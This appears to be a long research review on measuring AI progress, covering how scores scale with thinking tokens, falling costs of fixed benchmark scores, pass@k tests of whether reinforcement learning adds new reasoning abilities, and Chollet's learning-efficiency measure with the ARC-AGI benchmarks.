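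The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the smaller budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If every model's horizon had risen sevenfold, the trend would have moved up without becoming steeper. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

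The likely cause is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI identified the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. That minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones newer models have only just become able to do. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

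AISI offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is only a rough guide, because the steps are steeper than in AISI's fitted relationship, where tokens grow no faster than time. The 14-hour figure is probably less precise than the 2-hour one, because the estimate depends on where failures begin and the models fail few tasks at high budgets.

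### Whether newer models gain more from each token

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) seems at first to contradict AISI. The analysis was a fellowship project with the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Such a ban would be less effective if developers could make up for lost training by letting models think for longer.

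Ruiloba Portilla grouped published benchmark results by the number of tokens used and averaged the scores of the ten best models in each group, then fitted a straight line to score against tokens for each half-year. The slope, which is the gain per extra token, showed no consistent trend over time. But newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their scores peaked at a larger token budget.

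The slope can miss a real improvement because it is measured per token rather than per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an old model rises from 40% to 60% over its first 10,000 tokens and then stops improving, while a new one rises from 60% to 85% over 100,000. The new model gains more in total and scores higher at every budget, but it gains only 0.25 points per thousand tokens, compared with the old model's 2 points over its first 10,000.

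The two studies also measure different things. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model the same wide range of budgets, while Ruiloba Portilla mostly compared different models that had used different numbers of tokens. Much of the MIRI data comes from exam questions, which leave less room for long work than hacking or programming. So the results don't conflict directly, and both studies find that newer models score higher and can use larger budgets. AISI's design is better for measuring how much a particular model gains from more tokens, although it covers only a few models from two companies.

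One comparison in the MIRI analysis comes closer to a true sweep of thinking budgets. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model was trained with nine times as much computation. Each has three settings for how long it thinks. The larger model scored higher everywhere. It gained about five times as much per token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but less per token than the smaller one on tau2-bench.

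Ruiloba Portilla also estimates how much extra thinking makes up for less training. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that this tenfold saving in training requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders.

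The exchange rate is probably even lower when measured in computation instead of tokens, because models with less training also tend to be smaller. If size grows with the square root of training computation, the less trained models are about a third as large and use about a third as many FLOP per token. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation. Models with less training also level off at lower scores, and beyond that point no number of extra tokens can substitute for more training.

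### Longer thinking and better thinking

Reasoning models improved on earlier language models partly because they think for longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to find out how much of the gain this explains by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably developed from. The newer model had extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reasoning that led to good answers.

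Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at several thinking budgets and read off its score at the number of tokens the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's score is the gain from better thinking. The rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

| Benchmark | Better thinking (points) | Longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
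| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same pair of models and attributed about half of the gain to longer thinking. They compared the older model with the newer one's no-thinking mode, but even in that mode the newer model wrote about twice as much. Ord's method corrects for the extra length, but it assumes that the extra training started from the older model. If Anthropic had first improved that model in other ways, the gain from better thinking would be smaller than 6 points on MATH.

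The split depends on which change comes first, as it did for SAT solvers. Ord changes the model first and then its budget. He has no result for the older model with 30 times as many tokens. If the older model couldn't use the extra tokens, extending its budget first would add nothing, and the new training would then account for all 34 points on MATH. Averaging over the two orders would then put longer thinking's share at 41% instead of 82%. Ord does recognise that training taught the model to use long answers well. His figures are best for estimating how much of the gain would remain if users couldn't pay for longer answers.

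Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues more generally that reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length too little to drive AI progress. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that models now use more tokens partly because they do bigger jobs, just as a person costs more for a week's work than for an hour's. Redwood Research would therefore measure a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task, and expects that most progress in 2025 came without an increase in that share.

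The charts in that argument use made-up data, but AISI's finding that tokens rise roughly in proportion to human time supports the argument. The argument makes it risky to extend Ord's percentages to later models, which people use for much longer tasks. It doesn't undermine his table, where both models answered the same questions and the newer one used up to 30 times as many tokens.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

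Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. In their best-known example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

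Costs in the example fell faster than average partly because it starts when a model had just reached the score for the first time. Costs fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove this effect. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found total falls of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the prices of these close to cost. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices left an estimate for better algorithms, which here include better data and smaller models:

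| Annual fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The two estimates for algorithms agree well, although the totals don't. The margins of error are wide, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5 for the GPQA total. On a software benchmark, there were too few data to rule out the possibility that prices hadn't fallen. Other price estimates are even less stable. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a general index of AI ability fell by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average of the same trends gave 32,000-fold, but leaving out one score threshold reduced that average to 27-fold.

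Record scores became more expensive even as the cost of matching old scores fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much. Rising costs also make it harder to afford testing a model across a range of thinking budgets. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

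Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much progress accompanied higher spending by comparing the rise in scores over time with and without an adjustment for price. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the adjustment cut the rate of progress by 48% on GPQA Diamond but by only about 15% on AIME. It made no difference on GPQA among record-setting models alone, but there were just seven of these, probably too few to separate the effect of price from the passage of time.

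### Tasks where longer thinking lowers the score

Hariri and colleagues point out that the definition of a capability curve doesn't require it to rise. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which it falls. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to count the fruits, of which there are always two.

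Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was snippets of computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The reasoning often came close to the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 lost less accuracy on the fruit questions. When the researchers raised its thinking setting, it reasoned for longer and did better on the code version.

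The largest fall was DeepSeek R1's, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. The drop appeared when the researchers let the model choose its own reasoning length and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones, but not when they asked for longer reasoning directly. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the extra length may not cause the errors. Opus 4 got worse in both setups, which is stronger evidence that longer reasoning hurts performance.

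Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the effect may be uncommon in ordinary use. But some sweeps can't detect it. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved from the first correct answer onwards, even if the model later changes its answer, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or the last answer in tests without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The difference was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

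On tasks like these, a pure speed gain can lower a score. Suppose a system's accuracy peaks after one minute of thinking and it always uses all the time it has. On a machine ten times as fast, it passes that peak after six seconds and gives a worse answer at the end of the minute.

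## Testing whether training added new abilities or made old ones more reliable

Extra training has turned ordinary language models into reasoning models that score much higher on mathematics and programming. Some of the improvement could be a reasoning gain, meaning that the new model solves problems the older one never would have. The rest could be an efficiency gain, meaning that the new model needs one attempt at problems the older one would have solved on its fiftieth. To separate the two, researchers give the older model hundreds of attempts at each problem and check whether it solves as many as the new one.

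### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Much of this extra training is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each against a known solution or a set of tests, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Earlier reinforcement learning relied on people's preferences between answers. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) consider this preference-based approach effective for broad qualities such as helpfulness but poorly suited to multi-step reasoning.

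A common method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight tries.

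There is therefore some reason to expect that this training mostly reinforces solutions the model can already produce. But practice on problems it can solve might also teach it methods that work on problems it can't, so answering the question requires an experiment.

### pass@k and repeated attempts

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

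$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% success rate fails 98% of the time, so its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%.

Testers don't know $p$. They could make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and put $c/n$ into the formula, but on average the result would be too low. The unbiased estimator is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

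The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. If one of ten attempts is correct, half of the possible groups of five leave it out, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simple formula gives 41%.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k on each problem, and it depends on how the model's chance of success varies between problems. If a model has a 2% chance on every problem, its pass@64 is 73%. If it has a 4% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest, it still averages 2% per attempt, but its pass@64 is only 46%.

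*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of problems a model solved kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, one model solved 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. If the model had a 15.9% chance on every task, it would have solved virtually all of them in 250 attempts, so its chance on many tasks must have been close to zero.

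Two models' pass@k curves can also cross. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and training raises that chance to 100% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 50%, so the trained model is much more reliable on a single attempt. But it can no longer solve half of the problems, so the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts.

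### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossing in many open models. For mathematics, the paper compared Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions trained further with reinforcement learning. Each model made 128 or 1,024 attempts at every mathematics problem. The paper also tested programming and questions about images.

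The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 new ones from the same collection:

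| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer new problems than before training.

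Results on individual problems follow the same pattern. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. On one stretch of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

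A loss of variety explains part of the decline, since a trained model tends to repeat the same approach. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

In the same study, a model trained by distillation on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. The test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

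Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base models. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning did not expand the range of problems the models could solve in these experiments. They showed that the base model gives the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own more typical ones, but they checked this on only two problems.

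### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A base model that gets a problem right once in 1,024 attempts may simply have been lucky. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the written reasoning are right. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

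They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Checking so many solutions by hand would have taken too long, so a smaller AI model judged each one several times. By the ordinary measure, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was judged too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

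The advantage did not appear on every benchmark. On two easier ones, the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement, perhaps because the training covered only math problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. In large groups, the average advantage of an attempt with valid reasoning is

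$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so training favours valid reasoning. But if $p_c$ is zero, the model never produces any valid reasoning to reward. The formula therefore explains why a model reasons correctly more often, but not how it would learn to solve a problem for which it has never produced a valid solution.

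The two teams disagree about how often base models reach correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small and come from different models than Wen and colleagues' results. The AI judge might also have marked down sound solutions that skipped steps, because it had to check whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate. Human mathematicians could settle the matter fairly by grading both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

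### Formatting and longer training

Some apparent gains have little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. On a single-attempt test, all 29 would look newly solved. They then gave the untrained model more attempts:

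| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@k of the untrained model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model could already solve each of the 29 problems. However, the problems were fairly easy, and almost a quarter of its attempts succeeded, so the result is only weak evidence about what training does for much harder ones.

In a similar model, Du and colleagues graded answers with and without requiring the right format. Brief reinforcement learning raised the score that required it from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of answers in the right format from 9.2% to 53.3%. The score that ignored format changed much less. They also raised the untrained model's stricter score to 19.2% by strengthening a few of its internal features, mostly those linked to layout, such as the breaks between steps. Most of the early gain therefore came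 from writing answers that the grader could read. Formatting can distort pass@k in the same way, because a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

Training for 2,000 more steps raised the model's mathematics score, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model could still have become more reliable at using old abilities rather than gained new ones.

Supporters of reinforcement learning often reply that the experiments with negative results stopped too early. Wen and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that used prolonged training. The ProRL researchers reported new patterns of reasoning, though they acknowledged some losses in pass@k. They suspected that earlier work had used too few training steps and too narrow a range of problems. Wen and colleagues also cite the model AceReason-Nemotron, which stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. Longer training alone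 is unlikely to explain these results, since pass@256 fell steadily as Yue and colleagues trained their model for longer. A wider range of training problems may matter more.

### Training on problems that the base model fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem that the model always fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that signal. They gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem and chose ten problems that it solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20 problems, then used reinforcement learning on a larger set of suitable difficulty. Each model went through this cycle three times.

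Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Before training, models failed a test problem on all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the curriculum turned 226 of these into successes. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models also lost 38 problems they had solved before. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, and 226 to 38 is far too uneven for that.

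It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the gain. The worked solutions came from outside the model, and distillation had already expanded the range of problems models could solve in Yue and colleagues' tests. The main comparison doesn't show how much the model would have improved from the 20 solutions per cycle alone.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500, a much easier set. Yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge competition mathematics. It may have run out of tokens or used a format that the grader rejected. If so, part of its improvement could come from shorter or correctly formatted answers.

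Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes worked too. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. Unless the gain came only from better formatting, it is a counterexample to the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

### Agents that can search

If an agent cannot carry out a sequence of dependent steps, giving it more attempts may not help. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may first have to look up who the director is. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to $T$ rounds of tool use.

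They use it to separate two effects of training. Let $\mathcal{B}_T$ be the set of problems that a model can solve with $T$ rounds:

- *Capability expansion* means that the trained model's set contains at least one problem that is missing from the base model's set.
- *Efficiency improvement* means that, on a problem in both sets, the trained model is more likely to succeed on a single attempt.

Training can add new abilities and make old ones more reliable at the same time. It counts as an expansion if the model learns to solve at least one new problem, even if it can solve fewer problems overall.

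The formal definition of $\mathcal{B}_T$ allows unlimited attempts. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so it would eventually write any answer, and no training could expand its set. Some sampling methods avoid this by discarding unlikely tokens. In practice, Zhai and colleagues used 64 attempts and up to five searches.

They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of expert examples. These are the numbers of problems, out of 100 of each type, that each version solved at least once:

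| Type of problem | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics without search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the linked questions, the base model scored slightly higher with one attempt (36.3% to 33.5%), but the model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do.

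The evidence that training added new abilities is weak. The trained model solved five linked questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. Six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. On mathematics, which the training didn't cover, each model solved three problems that the other missed. The linked questions may not have needed two searches, because the base model solved 67 of them with only one.

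The comparison with imitation is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine linked questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and failed on only one that the imitation-trained model solved. Imitation also left the model with fewer search strategies, about 15 different sequences per question compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

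Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to *reweighting*, in which training makes the base model's more successful strategies more common without adding many new ones. That sounds more like better reliability, which can look like new abilities when the number of attempts is limited, as can happen in budget sweeps.

### Lucky guesses, missed solutions and memorised answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts, so a high pass@k can mean very little on such problems. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that their base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the pass@k curves kept a similar shape. Programming is a safer test because a program that passes a full set of tests is very hard to guess.

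A limited number of attempts causes the opposite error. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (with 95% confidence). After 256 failures the limit is about 1.2%, and after 1,024 it is 0.3%. If the old and new models both have a 1% success rate on a problem and get 64 attempts each, there is a 25% chance that only the new model solves it, which makes the problem look newly solved. Testers can guard against this by giving the old model a fresh set of attempts at every problem that looks newly solved, and by counting the problems only the old model solved as well as those only the new one solved.

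The number of attempts, $k$, is also an imperfect measure of how much compute each model uses. Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer, so a trained model may use many more tokens than its base model at the same $k$. Matching total tokens instead would give the base model extra attempts, which would strengthen the case that it can catch up.

Contaminated benchmarks also distort the comparison. If a problem was in the base model's training data, the model may recall the solution after a few attempts, and solving it after further training then doesn't show a new ability. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination for the two easier benchmarks where the base model did well.

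Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly short training runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models might discover methods that small ones don't, and leading companies can train for far longer on far more varied tasks. These results are therefore a poor basis for claims about what reinforcement learning can do at that scale.

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues note that extra attempts directly improve performance in programming and formal proofs, where a computer can check each one. Without a checker, a user with 64 attempts from a model that succeeds 2% of the time has on average one correct answer and 63 wrong ones. Taking the most common answer won't help if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right. Training that raises the success rate to 50% is therefore very valuable to this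 user, even if it doesn't let the model solve any new problems. With a checker, the base model would need about 35 attempts to have a 50% chance of producing a correct answer.

### Results that would count as a reasoning gain

A convincing test would use problems published after the base model's training data ended, with answers that are hard to guess. Testers would set the maximum token budget in advance and help the base model as much as they could, for example by showing it the required format. They would then look for problems that the base model never solves within that budget, even on a second set of attempts, but that the trained model solves repeatedly with valid reasoning. The problems gained through training would also have to outnumber those lost by more than chance could explain.

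Suppose a base model fails all 1,024 attempts at each of 20 such problems, and the trained model solves ten of them at least half the time. The base model's success rate on each of those ten is probably below 0.3%, so training has made success more than 150 times as likely. That would be a reasoning gain at the number of attempts tested, whether it came from reinforcement learning or from a teacher's solutions. To attribute it to reinforcement learning, the testers would need to repeat the training without the teacher.

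## Measuring how much experience a system needs to learn

A pass@k test can show that training improved a model, but not how much practice the improvement took. Two laboratories might build equally good models, one from a thousand problems and the other from a million. The first has a learning gain over the second, which is easy to miss if they measure learning in days.

Suppose a program learns to spot tumours from a million labelled X-rays and reads 100,000 a day. The table compares it with three invented alternatives that reach the same accuracy:

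| Program | Different X-rays | Times it reads each | Readings per day | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Original on a chip ten times as fast | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Better learner | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Learner that rereads | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |

The faster chip and the better learner both finish in a day, but the original program still needs a million X-rays on the faster chip. The program that rereads also has a learning gain, though it saves no time or computation. If a hospital has only 100,000 X-rays, the original program will fall short on either chip, and the faster chip will only make it run out of X-rays sooner. Cleaner data can also reduce the number of examples needed without any change in the learner, as in Patel and Han's experiments.

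### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes the expected value of

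$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over tasks. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts practising.

Chollet measures everything in the denominator, and the difficulty in the numerator, as amounts of information. Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and $H(S)$ its length. $H(S \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when given $X$.

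- Priors are the share of $S$ that the starting system already supplies, $1 - H(S \mid \text{start})/H(S)$.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that each step of practice offers. Chollet adds this up over all the steps and divides by $H(S)$.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of $S$ still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.

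Suppose $S$ is 1,000 bits long and the starting system supplies 400 of them, so priors are 0.4. Practice offers another 300 bits, so experience is 0.3, and the remaining 300 bits make the difficulty 0.3. With skill set to 1, the system scores $0.3/(0.4 + 0.3)$, or about 0.43. A slower learner that has to see everything twice has experience of 0.6 and scores $0.3/(0.4 + 0.6)$, or 0.30.

The formula doesn't include clock time, so a faster chip leaves the score unchanged. Chollet lists time, computation, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that someone could add. A system that starts out with the answers, such as a chess program that looks up perfect endgame moves in a table, scores close to zero however well it performs, because it has nothing left to work out.

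Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that acquiring them efficiently is one sign of intelligence.

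A more practical objection is that the priors of a model trained on most public text are impossible to measure, because nobody knows which parts of the training data helped with a given task. The size of the data isn't the problem, since knowledge unrelated to the task barely counts against a system. Chollet conceded in 2019 that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on tests that list the knowledge they assume.

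### ARC puzzles

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to be such a test. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids and has its own unstated rule, which turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second one exactly. The puzzles use no language and assume only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as what objects are, how to count to about ten, and basic geometry.

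The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reviews the earlier tests.

AI models have nearly solved both benchmarks. In ARC Prize's results up to November 2026, several models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores show skill but are weak evidence of learning efficiency, because the models may have practised. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and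 didn't mention ARC. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, though it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score.

Under Chollet's original rules, AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Strictly applied, these rules would exclude every large language model.

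The objection is much weaker against systems that start with no pretraining. CompressARC, for example, uses no outside data, and ARC Prize reports that it solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scores 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the training data is known, anyone can train another method on the same puzzles and see which learns more from them.

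A system can have prior knowledge built into its design even if it uses no training data. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a solver with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The program includes hand-written pattern-matchers for things such as objects and shapes, and there is no agreed way to convert those into an equivalent number of examples. The objection therefore rules out a trustworthy intelligence score for most systems, but it still allows experiments in which all participants start with the same knowledge.

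### Cost per task

ARC Prize publishes the cost of each task alongside the score because a developer can get a high score by paying for a huge search. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 a task, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers at 54% for $30 a task, nearly 14 times the cost. Case and Danger's solver costs $0.000035 a task.

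Cost per task excludes the cost of training and doesn't measure how many puzzles the system saw beforehand, so a model that had memorised the answers would look extremely efficient.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, predicted that the next version, ARC-AGI-3, would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. Released in March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told how to play or what the goal is, and has to find out by pressing up to five keys, undoing moves or clicking on cells. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

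Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for a million tokens before pressing a key and still use only one action. The action count therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, plus the moves needed to carry out the solution once the player understands the rules.

Ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, the testers rank the people who finished it by number of actions and take the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. If that person needed $h$ actions and the AI needed $a$, the AI's score for the level is

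$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap that gives slight credit for beating the person. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{15} \approx 47\%$$

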